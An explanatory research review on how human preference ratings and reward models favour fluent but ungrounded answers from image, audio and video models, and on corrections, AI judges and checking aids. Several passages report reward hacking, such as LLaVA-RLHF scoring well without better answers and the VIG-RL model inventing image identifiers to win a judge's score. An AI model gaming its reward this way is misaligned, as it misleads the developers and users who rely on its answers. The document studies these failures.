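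Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of written answers by giving five text models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowd workers then marked errors in the answers, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error.

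Crowd workers underestimated factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers did, but the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Factual errors lowered quality scores much less than a refusal to answer did.

A separate test suggests that raters' general impression of a response influences how they judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with the wrong question, which made it irrelevant but not false. They instructed workers to judge facts independently of the question, but the workers still marked these responses as less factual. A rater who likes a confident answer could make the opposite mistake and assume that its facts are right.

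The correlation of 0.68 doesn't show which quality causes the other, since confidence may be more justified in a good answer. The comparison with the researchers' labels is better evidence, though the researchers knew what they were testing when they made them. The answers were also text-only, so the results show that a confident tone can hide errors from people who would have to look up the facts, which is similar to having to search a recording but not the same.

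### When voters can see the citations but not the support

Citations are a closer parallel. Readers can count an answer's citations at a glance, but to check whether they support the answer, readers have to open and read each cited page. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where people asked a question, received answers from two anonymous models with web search, and chose the better one.

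The researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model and found that more citations and greater length were both associated with winning. For about 800 conversations, a language model then checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), and contradicting citations had no significant effect.

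For two otherwise equal answers, a coefficient of 0.27 means that a one-unit advantage on the researchers' standardised scale raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 57 percent. If *f* were 0.57 instead of 0.7, the threshold in the model would fall from a third to about 15 percent, so raters would have to skip a great many checks before the false answer won most comparisons. But the 57 percent is an average across voters who opened the pages and voters who didn't, so the effect on those who didn't may be stronger.

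Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, so models may simply be adding loosely related citations to answers that are better for other reasons. The length coefficient was 0.156 for simple factual questions and 0.334 overall, so how much people favour longer answers depends on what they ask.

By contrast, researchers judging answers on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, controlling for length, content and the models that wrote the answers. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. A wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8 points, and length had no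 significant effect.

These raters had access to the cited sources, as did the 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise behind *ResearchQA*, a second and much smaller dataset in the reanalysis. Hou and colleagues found that the *ResearchQA* annotators penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Raters can easily spot this mismatch in the answer itself, so the penalty shows attention to detail but not that anyone read the sources.

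The contrast with Search Arena weakens the third premise as a general rule, because it shows that expert raters can avoid being swayed by the presence of references. It doesn't show why, since the experts differed from the public in knowledge, motivation and the questions they asked. Experts may also need less effort to check an answer if they already know a cited paper and don't have to open it.

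*SciArena* also compares its length coefficient of 0.141 with those of three public voting sites: 0.25 for ordinary text chats, 0.27 for chats about images and 0.33 for web search. The image figure is only slightly higher than the text figure, which suggests that people don't rely much more on wording when an answer concerns an image. But users who upload a photo can see it and often know what it shows, so checking may take them almost no effort. Nobody has published a comparable coefficient for votes on answers about long recordings.

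### When listeners dislike long answers

Length can also lower an answer's ratings. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had three people judge each of GPT-4's answers to 80 requests, both as text and as speech. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for suitable length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in speech, and the score for amount of information fell from 1.72 to 1.59. Most of the low scores were for answers that were too long or contained too much information. Correctness ratings barely changed, from 1.97 to 1.99.

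Broukhim and colleagues likewise found a weaker preference for longer replies among listeners than among readers. Long spoken answers take up the listener's time, which could lower *f*. But neither study gave people a recording to check the answers against. Raters of answers about audio usually read those answers, and reading a long one takes much less effort than checking the recording. The weaker preference for long spoken answers therefore limits the argument more when it is applied to voice assistants than to written answers about sound.

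### Are ungrounded answers more detailed?

An answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with four claims has a 19 percent chance of containing an error, and one with ten has a 40 percent chance. But the longer answer also contains 9.5 true claims on average, compared with 3.8 for the shorter one. A rater who prefers the longer answer may be reasonable, unless the task is to avoid errors.

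Later claims in an answer may also be more likely to be wrong. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that errors cluster towards the end of captions, where models turn to smaller objects. A model's earlier words can also cause errors. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a scene after writing a sentence with the word "several". When the researchers hid that sentence from the model, it counted four.

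The same researchers give the best objection, which is that some of the evidence linking detail with error comes from faulty measurement. They ran CHAIR, a common automatic test, on LLaVA-1.5's captions for 500 images and found that more than 55 percent of the errors it flagged weren't errors. The test treated "passenger" in a description of a seat as a passenger in the image, and counted a toilet bowl as a bowl. It also marked real objects as invented when they were missing from the human captions it used as an answer key. Both faults affect detailed captions most. Feng and colleagues also developed a way of generating captions that added detail while keeping errors low.

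Training data don't settle the matter either. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared answer lengths in three sets of preferences about images. In POVID, where the rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations added, the preferred answer was longer in only 31.5 percent of pairs. In RLHF-V, where people corrected models' mistakes, it was longer in 67.8 percent. Adding errors and removing them can both lengthen an answer, depending on how people or models rewrite it.

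Li and colleagues also trained reward models without the images. On new pairs from the same dataset, these models predicted the preferred answer almost as well as models that received the images. Their accuracy was 85.4 percent against 87.1 percent for VLFeedback, whose labels came from an AI model, and 85.5 percent against 87.0 percent for RLHF-V. Most of the labels can evidently be predicted from the text alone. The people who annotated RLHF-V may still have used the images, because a recognisable style in their corrections could also have made the labels predictable. A developer therefore can't tell from a label's predictability whether the annotator looked at the image.

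The labels in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also give mixed evidence. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers with more complex language, so a rater who took complexity as a sign of accuracy would have been partly right. But cautious answers also had fewer errors, and crowd workers trusted them less. Premise 4 seems to hold for length, in the sense that longer answers more often contain at least one error. Whether it holds for fluency in general depends on the models and on what makes their answers fluent.

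### Raters who check and still choose the flawed answer

Suppose a rater looks at the lamp post, sees that the bicycle mentioned in description B isn't there, and still prefers B because everything else in it is right. Making the check easier would not change that label, because the rater has already found the error.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs of this in judgements of text summaries. A summary should count as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence in four widely used datasets and compared the results with people's verdicts on whole summaries. These verdicts followed the average sentence score more closely than the strict rule. A manual review found errors in a substantial share of the summaries people had judged faithful.

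Those people may have noticed the errors and forgiven them, or they may never have found them. Both explanations predict similar labels, but the remedies differ. In the model, forgiveness lowers *a*. If *a* falls below one half while *f* stays above one half, the fluent, false answer wins most comparisons at any checking rate.

Developers can make annotators less likely to forgive errors in well-written answers by asking them to judge correctness and preference separately. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for images, annotators judged whether each of two answers was correct and which they preferred. The preference decided the label only if both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so a wrong answer couldn't beat a correct one on style.

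This procedure may also raise the checking rate, because raters must judge whether the answer is true, which a general preference doesn't require. But a rater can still click "correct" without looking. Someone must also decide which errors count. In a pilot, some annotators raised points that the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, so annotators were instructed to focus on major errors and omissions. Under such a rule, a rater might notice that the answer mentions a background bicycle that isn't in the image, and reasonably let it pass.

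### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary only the effort needed to check answers and measure which answers raters prefer. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort but measured whether people accepted an AI's answer. *CapArena*, *Search Arena* and the news-caption study recorded preferences but didn't vary the effort. The argument's final step, that labels favour ungrounded answers more when checking takes more effort, is therefore an inference from separate findings.

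A direct test could use the waiting times from the copying experiments. Raters would read two answers about a photo and could hold down a button to see it. The photo would appear immediately for one group, after 10 seconds for another and after 60 seconds for the third. All three groups could look at the same photo for as long as they liked, so only the wait would differ. Comparing photos with films wouldn't work as well, because films also make errors harder to notice.

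For each photo, the researchers would write four answers: plain and true, plain and false, fluent and true, and fluent and false. The false versions would change one claim, and the fluent versions would make the same claims as the plain ones in better prose. The main comparison would be between the plain, true answer and the fluent, false one. Comparing answers that differ only in prose would measure the effect of fluency alone. Adding true or false details would require another set of answers, since detail and style may have different effects.

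The researchers could estimate *a* by adding a group of raters who must view the photo, and *f* by adding a group who never receive it. Recording who waited for the photo would give an upper limit on *q* for each delay. The researchers could then calculate *P* in advance and compare it with the actual choices. If the formula failed, one likely reason would be that raters check selectively, for example only when an answer seems suspicious.

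A minute's wait lowers the hourly earnings of raters who are paid a fixed fee per comparison, while hourly pay removes most of that loss. Paying half of each group per comparison and half by the hour would show whether raters skip checks to protect their earnings or because waiting is tedious. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the false answer's share of wins, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers would need about 390 independent judgements per delay. They would need more if each rater judged many pairs.

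If the argument is right, the fluent, false answer should win more often as the delay grows, and eventually more than half the time. If raters who skip the photo are guessing, its share of wins should rise towards 50 percent and stop there. If they distrust polished answers they haven't checked, its share should level off below 50 percent. If the false answer wins even among raters who had to look at the photo, they must have either missed the error or been willing to forgive it.

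## What models learn from comparisons and from corrections

A preference label doesn't show which claim decided the rater's choice. A reward model has to learn what raters responded to from many labels, and it may learn to favour length or tone instead of truth. A correction, in which the rater rewrites the false part of an answer, removes much of this ambiguity.

### One label for ten claims

Suppose two answers about the street photo each make ten claims, nine of which are true and the same in both. Answer A's tenth claim is that nothing leans against the lamp post, while answer B's is that a blue bicycle does. A also has 50 words and contains two hedges ("probably", "appears to be"), while B has 70 words and no hedges. A rater looks at the photo and picks A.

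Imagine a very simple reward model that multiplies three features by weights and adds up the results. All the weights start at zero, so it gives each answer a 50 percent chance of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, one training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - P)\,(x_A - x_B)$$

where *η* is the step size (here 1), *P* is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, and *x* stands for an answer's features.

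| Feature | A | B | Difference | New weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False claims | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Length in tens of words | 5 | 7 | −2 | −1 |
| Hedges | 2 | 0 | +2 | +1 |

A now scores 4.5 points more than B, but the false claim accounts for only 0.5 of them. The exact split depends on the units, but the label doesn't identify the false claim as the reason A is better. If the rater had picked B without checking the photo, every sign would reverse, and the model would reward the false claim along with length and confidence.

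More labels help if they include long answers that are true and short ones that are false, but not if the true answers are the short ones throughout the data. Length is also easier to learn than truth, because a model can count words without using the photo.

If the rater instead corrects only the words about the bicycle in B, the two versions have the same style and almost the same length, so nearly the whole update goes toward correcting the false claim.

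In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple scoring layer on top of a frozen model. Apart from a rescaling, the layer's best weights are the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, with pairs it still tends to misrank counting more. They also trained a scorer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The scorer matched only 36 percent of the labels in Multimodal RewardBench, worse than guessing, and selected the more hallucinated captions in every test where it picked among a model's outputs. They attribute these results to the human and model captions differing in author, length and style as well as in factual accuracy.

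Scorers trained on captions with small edits, such as a red fence changed to blue, reached 66 to 73 percent. Even these scorers learned to respond to length. On the benchmark's safety questions, where length matters a lot, one scored 99.8 percent and a larger one scored 18.7 percent.

### Ten thousand comparisons and a weak reward model

LLaVA-RLHF, a 2023 model from Sun and colleagues, shows how such a reward model can fail. The researchers paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons in which raters picked the less hallucinated answer. The reward model matched 65 percent of held-out labels, close to the 69 percent consistency observed among the raters. If 69 percent is how often two raters agreed, and each pair of answers had one right choice, the raters' average accuracy was at most about 85 percent.

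In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the answers of the model it was training. This led to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving answers that people consider better. Sun and colleagues thought the reward model missed hallucinations because they had built it from the same kind of model that wrote the answers, so it had similar trouble connecting text with images.

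To address this, they gave the reward model written facts about each image, both in training and when scoring. For many images, these were five captions that people had written for an existing dataset, and for others, three written explanations of the right answer. In one example, a caption includes "Javier's Tacos – Mexican Fast Food", so the reward model can reject the answer "American fast food" without reading the sign in the photo.

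This turns a visual check into a reading task, but it only catches errors that the captions contradict. Five short captions of a street might omit a real lamp post, so the lack of any mention of a bicycle wouldn't show that the bicycle was invented. The researchers also penalised wrong answers to questions with a known answer. They penalised length too, because they had noticed that training made answers longer and that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

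Sun and colleagues reported that LLaVA-RLHF improved on other models by 60 percent on MMHal-Bench, their own hallucination test. In a later human evaluation by the *RLHF-V* team, 72.6 percent of LLaVA-RLHF's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 80.8 percent for the original LLaVA. LLaVA-RLHF also had better instruction data and a newer language model, so training on preferences may explain only part of this modest difference.

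### Correcting the false words

When Yu and colleagues introduced *RLHF-V* in 2023, they criticised ranking as ambiguous and inefficient. Long answers have different strengths and flaws, so raters struggle to say which is better, and even a clear preference doesn't supply the right answer. If both answers misread a clock, for example, the preference label doesn't give the correct time. Ranking is also inefficient because a model needs a lot of data to learn which behaviours led to an overall verdict, and it may learn an irrelevant pattern instead, such as the use of certain words.

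They therefore asked annotators to rewrite the hallucinated segments of a model's answers and leave the rest unchanged. The dataset covered about 1,400 prompts. Answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or about 3,700 corrections overall. Of these, 41 percent involved objects, 20 percent positions and 16.5 percent numbers.

Each correction produces a pair in which the corrected answer, *y_w*, beats the original, *y_l*. Yu and colleagues trained on these pairs with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the answering model without a separate reward model. For one pair, the DPO loss is

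$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the image and prompt, *π* is the model in training, and *π*_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The constant *β*, which was 0.5, scales the difference between the two, and *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls as the corrected answer becomes more likely relative to the original one.

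Ordinary DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens, which are the words or parts of words a model writes one at a time. Yu and colleagues replaced that sum with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in u} \log p(y_i\mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log p(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

$$N = |u| + \gamma|c|$$

The terms are as follows:

- *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*_<*i*) is the probability of token *i*, given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it.
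- *u* is the set of tokens in unchanged segments, and |*u*| is their number.
- *c* is the set of tokens in corrected segments, and |*c*| is their number.
- *γ* is the extra weight on corrected segments, which the researchers set to 5.
- *N* is the total weight. Dividing by it stops an answer from scoring higher just for being longer.

If 8 of an answer's 64 tokens are in corrected segments, they carry 12.5 percent of the weight in an ordinary average and 40/96, or about 42 percent, when *γ* = 5.

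### How much the corrections achieved

On Object HalBench, which tests for invented objects in image descriptions, 50.5 percent of answers from the starting model, Muffin, contained an error, compared with 12.2 percent from RLHF-V. In the team's human evaluation of 146 answers, which covered every type of hallucination, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 74.7 to 55.5 percent. The paper's headline reduction of 34.8 percent refers only to object errors in that evaluation, which fell from 33.6 to 21.9 percent of answers.

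Half of the overall improvement came before the researchers used the corrections, when they trained the model on VQAv2, an older set of questions about images with human answers. That step alone reduced the share of answers with any hallucination to 65.1 percent. It did not reduce object errors, so the improvement there seems to come from the corrections.

The evidence for the weighted objective is weak. With ordinary DPO on the same corrections, 57.5 percent of answers contained a hallucination, which differs from the weighted result by about three answers out of 146. The weighting reduced position errors but increased number errors. Ordinary DPO already concentrates on the changes in a corrected pair, because the two versions are identical up to the first correction and the probabilities of the tokens before it cancel.

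To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues trained their model, Muffin, on 2,200 human preferences from LLaVA-RLHF instead of their own data. Training on just 200 corrected answers produced a similar hallucination rate. But the corrected answers were Muffin's own, while the LLaVA-RLHF preferences concerned another model's answers, so some of the advantage may come from showing a model its own mistakes rather than from the form of feedback.

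### Comparisons with scores and reasons

*MM-RLHF* (2025) recorded more about each comparison to try to get more out of it. Annotators scored and ranked the answers, and wrote a short reason for each score and for the ranking. If all the answers were equally bad, they wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they created a worse one by adding a deliberate error. The 30,000 prompts included about 4,200 on video and 2,000 on safety, and most of the rest were on images. Eight multimodal research experts supported the annotators and periodically checked their work, and low-quality samples went back for another round.

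Zhang and colleagues used these reasons to train a reward model that writes an assessment before it gives a score. The model chose the answer that annotators had ranked higher in 75 percent of 170 test pairs when trained without reasons, 79 percent when trained on the annotators' short reasons, and 85 percent when trained on reasons that GPT-4o had expanded. Accuracy reached 93 percent when the model received the human reasons during the test, but a reason such as "the description is incorrect" may reveal the verdict.

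GPT-4o matched the annotators in 74 percent of these pairs, which Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence that people are still necessary. They also select examples in which people noticed that a geometry question lacked essential information, or that a detail a question asked about wasn't in the image, while GPT-4o ranked the wrong answers as if one could be right. The 74 percent measures agreement with the project's own annotators, not accuracy against an independent answer key. GPT-4o matched the annotators in 95 percent of long-answer pairs and only 56 percent of short-answer pairs, although the researchers argue that models struggle most with subtle errors in long answers. Both figures are imprecise because there were only ten prompts per category.

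Careful comparisons seem to have made one model's answers much more appealing to people but did little to reduce its hallucinations. After training on *MM-RLHF*, LLaVA-OV-7B's win rate on WildVision, an automated test of conversation about images, rose from 15.2 to 37.2 percent. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5 percent, and the share of its image descriptions with invented objects fell only from 44.0 to 41.7 percent. A model may therefore learn little about how to ground its answers in what an image shows, even from a large, closely supervised set of comparisons. This result doesn't prove that comparisons can't teach grounding, because the dataset covers many other skills and its answers came from other, mostly larger models.

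The *MM-RLHF* reward model also soon fell behind Skywork-VL-Reward, which has the same number of parameters. On the hallucination section of *VL-RewardBench*, another test of reward models, *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists the *MM-RLHF* model at 50.5 percent and Skywork-VL-Reward at 79.8 percent.

### Replacing the human label

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced human labels with an open model's judgements of single claims. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt with the same settings, so that they differ little in style. A language model then splits each answer into claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The open model uses the image to estimate the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The answer with fewer claims for which "no" is more likely becomes the preferred one.

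People agreed with 96.7 percent of the resulting pairs, compared with 66.7 percent when the same labelling model scored whole answers. The check may have covered as few as 30 pairs, since the percentages match 29 and 20 out of 30. Still, the gap supports the idea that the main difficulty is judging ten claims at once.

The method reduced the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's answers with hallucinations from 67.1 to 44.5 percent in the same kind of human evaluation the team had used for *RLHF-V*. On Object HalBench, 10.1 percent of answers contained errors after training on the new data, compared with 28.5 percent after training on the human corrections from *RLHF-V*. Most of this advantage came from the choice of answers to compare rather than from using a model as the labeller, since the error rate rose to 25.7 percent when Yu and colleagues dropped the rule about generating both answers in the same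 way.

The supplement to *RLAIF-V* gives a reason the human corrections did poorly. The released *RLHF-V* dataset contains answers by five models, but none by LLaVA 1.5 7B, and different models make different mistakes. Corrections can lose value whenever a developer changes the model, and paying people to correct each new model's answers is expensive. A model judge can instead label new answers after every round of training.

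Replacing the human rater also creates new ways for a model to earn reward without being right. The model in *VIG-RL* (2026) had to write answers and insert relevant images. When the only reward was a model judge's overall score, the model's text scored 80.5, but its score for choosing the right images fell to zero because it invented the image identifiers. The researchers added a rule that checked the identifiers. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a judge gave separate scores for descriptions of images and of sound, and both counted equally towards the reward. But the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often as the sound score, and training made the model respond more to images without changing its response to sound.

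### High scores without the image

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues attribute the success of their text-only reward models to "unimodal spurious correlations", meaning features of the text alone that predict the label in one dataset but not in others. Even for reward models trained with images, removing the images at test time lowered accuracy by an average of only 2.8 percentage points.

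The problem appeared when the researchers tested each reward model on the other two datasets.

| Training data | How the preferences arose | Same dataset | Same dataset, no images in training or test | Other two datasets, with images |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V rated answers | 87.1% | 85.4% | 79.3% |
| POVID | Researchers' method added errors to good answers | 100.0% | 99.5% | 53.9% |
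| RLHF-V | People corrected models' answers | 87.0% | 85.5% | 71.3% |

On a new dataset, the reward models with images were on average 39.5 percentage points more accurate on pairs that a text-only model got right than on pairs it got wrong. Length explains little of this gap, because text-only models still did well after the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. In POVID, the added errors often came with details that the question hadn't asked for, so a model could learn to reject irrelevant details instead of false ones.

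These shortcuts can make using a reward model worse than not using one. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used the reward model trained on *RLHF-V* to pick one. On MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding, the chosen answers scored 39.9, compared with 43.4 without selection, but the score on a hallucination test improved from 3.26 to 3.55.

Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one and multiplies each pair's loss by

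$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{text}}}{L_{\mathrm{text}} + L_{\mathrm{main}}}$$

where *L*_text and *L*_main are the two models' losses on that pair. If the main loss is 0.5, a pair that the text-only model finds easy, with a loss of 0.1, gets a weight of about 0.17. One that it gets badly wrong, with a loss of 2, gets 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose wording doesn't give away the label. Average accuracy on other datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy on the original datasets fell slightly, from 91.4 to 90.2 percent.

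### Do shortcuts come from raters, data or training?

The way a dataset is built can be enough to create a strong shortcut, letting a model predict the preferred answer without the image. No raters chose between answers in POVID, yet a text-only model predicted 99.5 percent of its preferences. The style of the corrections may likewise explain why most *RLHF-V* labels could be predicted from the text, even though the annotators presumably looked at the images.

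Li and colleagues argue that models learn easy features first, and that text is easier to use than the fine detail of an image. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), training a small model on preferences between generated images reduced its accuracy on tests of visual understanding from 76.1 to 69.4 percent, with the largest losses on spatial relations. Adding specially built contrasting pairs raised that accuracy to 73.6 percent without lowering the model's accuracy on preferences. This reward model judges images instead of text answers, but the result shows that training on preferences can weaken the visual skill that judging requires.

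A model can avoid using the images even when every reward is correct. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained models on questions with checkable answers. Models trained without visual information but tested with images still achieved about half of the usual benchmark improvement at one size and almost four fifths at a larger size. Adding a caption that answered the training question reduced the improvement in a visual search skill by nearly two thirds. This is a reason to be cautious about using written facts as a training aid, although Sun and colleagues gave their captions to the reward model, not to the model answering the questions.

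How much raters contribute is unknown. None of the three datasets in Li and colleagues' study consists of ordinary human comparisons. To measure the raters' contribution, researchers could have two groups label the same pairs of answers, requiring only one group to inspect the images, and then train a text-only reward model on each group's labels. Any difference in how well the two models predict their own group's labels would come from the raters, because the answers and the training method would be the same.

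### What corrections cost and what they miss

Corrections have an advantage over comparisons when raters don't check. A rater who compares two answers without looking at the photo and picks the more fluent one produces a misleading label. If asked for a correction instead, the same rater will probably return the answer unchanged, which leaves no pair to train on. If a rater fixes one error and overlooks another, the overlooked error appears in both versions and has little effect. The low checking rate that favours the false answer in the earlier model of one comparison therefore mostly wastes money when raters write corrections.

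However, a rater can correct part of an answer without checking the rest. A rater who changes "three dogs" to "two dogs" has presumably counted them, but leaving a claim alone takes no effort, so the unchanged parts may be true or merely unchecked.

How much corrections add to annotation time, proportionally, depends on the medium. Shahriari and colleagues found corrections slower than yes/no answers, and in *EgoSPARK* the median review took 137 seconds longer when annotators edited something. An extra 137 seconds would more than double the 100 seconds in the illustrative comparison of two answers about a photo, but would add only 9 percent to the 1,500 seconds for a half-hour video. Corrections may therefore be a better use of time for long recordings, where finding the evidence takes much longer than writing down what was wrong, but *RLHF-V* tested them only on images.

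If 200 corrected answers are worth 2,200 comparisons, it is worth paying up to 11 times as much for a correction as for a comparison. At LLaVA-RLHF's 30 cents per comparison, that would be $3.30, or about ten minutes of work at $20 an hour. The true limit is probably lower, because the 200 answers came from the model being trained, which gave them an advantage.

Corrections of false segments also don't catch omissions. If an answer leaves out a dog in the image, the rater has nothing false to rewrite, but a rater comparing it with a fuller answer can prefer the one that mentions the dog. RLHF-V and GPT-4V had similar error rates on Object HalBench (12.2 and 13.6 percent), but GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects. *RLAIF-V* has the same weakness, because an answer with no claims gets the best possible score. GPT-4 preferred the trained 7B model to GPT-4V in 47.2 percent of comparisons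 on trustworthiness but only 22.5 percent overall.

Asking raters to add whatever is missing could make a model hallucinate more. When *RLHF-V* trained its model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, the model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its answers with hallucinations rose from 55.5 to 75.3 percent. The paper concluded that the model had learned to write more detail than it could perceive. Raters' additions could have the same effect if they describe things that the model can't make out.

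## Highlighting and retrieved evidence

Raters who compare answers and raters who correct them both have to find the part of the image, recording or video that decides each claim. Three aids can shorten that search:

- Difference marking underlines the words on which two answers disagree.
- Suspect-word marking highlights words that a detection model scores as probably ungrounded.
- Evidence retrieval takes the rater straight to the region of an image, or the moment in a recording or video, that bears on a claim.

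For the two descriptions of the street photo, difference marking would underline "small brown", "brick-fronted" and everything B adds about the bicycle. Suspect-word marking should highlight only the bicycle, and retrieval would zoom in on the lamp post. All of these aids show the rater where to look and leave the rater to judge what is there. A critique also gives the rater an argument to weigh that a claim is wrong.

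### What each aid saves

Marking reduces the number of claims a rater judges, while retrieval reduces the time spent playing the evidence. In the earlier invented example, a rater checks ten claims about a photo or a 30-minute video. If a detector marks three claims and the rater checks only those, the rater judges three claims instead of ten. If a retrieval system instead supplies one 30-second clip per claim, the rater still judges all ten but plays only five minutes of video.

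| Aid | Photo | 30-minute video |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 50 s | 1,350 s |
| Three suspect claims marked | 15 s | 1,245 s |
| One clip per claim | 50 s | 450 s |
| Both | 15 s | 135 s |

Marking alone saves 70 percent of the time for the photo but only 8 percent for the video, because the rater still has to watch it to check the three claims. Adding clips cuts the video check to a tenth of its original time.

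These savings assume that the seven unmarked claims are true and that each clip is enough to check its claim. A short clip can't show that nobody speaks for the rest of a recording. Invented events also have no matching clip to retrieve. If an answer says a cat crosses the street when none does, the system may return a clip of a dog crossing it. A rater who sees no cat in that clip still doesn't know whether one crosses elsewhere in the video.

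### Two aids for very long videos

Islam and Song combined difference marking with retrieval when they asked people to check the preferences in their test of model judges. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each of 152 pairs of answers. The answers in a pair differed only in visual details. Workers could step through the underlined differences or turn the underlining off. They had to pick one answer and explain their choice in at least 20 words.

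The evidence for each question came from two video segments of up to half an hour each, but workers received only short clips. To choose the clips, the researchers gave both segments and their transcripts to Qwen-3.7-Plus, an AI model that can process video. The model located the two things the question asked about and the evidence for each sentence of the reference answer, which the researchers treated as correct.

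Of the 456 ratings, 93.0 percent favoured the intended answer, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.781. All three workers agreed on 126 of the 152 pairs, and the majority chose the intended answer in 147. Workers chose the left and right answers almost equally often. The ratings took 87 hours in total. Each worker's median time per rating was between 7 and 11 minutes, although watching both segments once at normal speed could have taken an hour. At an average wage of $8.23 an hour, each rating cost about $1.57, or about $4.70 for the three ratings of each pair.

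The study had no unaided group, so it can't show how much either aid improved speed or accuracy. It also suited both aids unusually well, because the answers were edited versions of the same text. A simple text comparison could find every difference between them, and any error they shared could be left unmarked without affecting which was better. Two answers written independently share far less wording, so difference marking would underline most of both.

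Retrieval also had an advantage because it could use the reference answer, which developers usually don't have when they collect ratings of new answers. They would have to search for evidence using the claims in the answers themselves, and a false claim could cause the system to retrieve a misleading moment.

### Why the human and model scores aren't comparable

The workers scored 93.0 percent, and the best model judge, Gemini-3.7-Flash, scored 75.4 percent on all 630 pairs. This gap doesn't measure judgement alone, because the workers watched clips from the right segments, while the judge received 128 still frames, with accompanying audio, that a retrieval system had picked from about 100 hours of video. The best retrieval system ranked both correct segments in its top ten for only 37.9 percent of questions.

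Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong. In about 61 percent of them, the retrieval system never found the deciding evidence. In another 15 percent, it found the right 30-second passage, but the sampled frames missed the deciding moment. For example, a documentary showed the on-screen label "spiny dogfish", but no sampled frame captured it. The judges relied on the transcript, which named a different species in an unrelated passage. A rater who received the wrong clip could easily make the same mistake.

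Giving three weaker judges the right segments improved their results by 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 62.9 and 73.6 percent, which is less than this breakdown might suggest. These judges still worked from frames sampled across about an hour of video, so even this comparison favours the human workers. A fair test would give the best judge the same clips the workers got.

### How well models mark the wrong words

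Marking suspect words requires a model that can find errors. Researchers usually measure the model's precision, the share of marked words that are wrong, and its recall, the share of wrong words it marks. F1 combines the two into a single score that is high only if both are high. If an answer contains ten wrong words and a model marks eight words, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67.

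Detectors do best on short answers. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 9,000 answers from six models to questions about images, averaging under ten words. As a detector, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had an average F1 of 0.71 on answers by five of the models and 0.66 on answers by the sixth. It had also helped create the labels, along with Anthropic's Claude 5.0 Opus. The two gave identical labels for 83 percent of responses across the whole dataset, and people reviewed the disagreements.

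GPT-6.1 Sol probably didn't gain much from helping with the labels, since Gemini-3.8-Flash, which didn't help, scored 0.69 on the same five sets of answers. A bigger concern is that errors both labelling models missed would usually count as correct words. Detectors that miss the same errors would then appear more accurate than they are.

Errors are much harder to detect in long descriptions. In *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators corrected captions that Gemini-3-Pro had written for 1,000 images, including photos, charts, film frames and screenshots. The captions averaged more than 200 words. The corrected words served as the answer key, and each detector had to copy the caption and tag the words it judged wrong. The best recall was 0.16 and the best F1 was 0.13.

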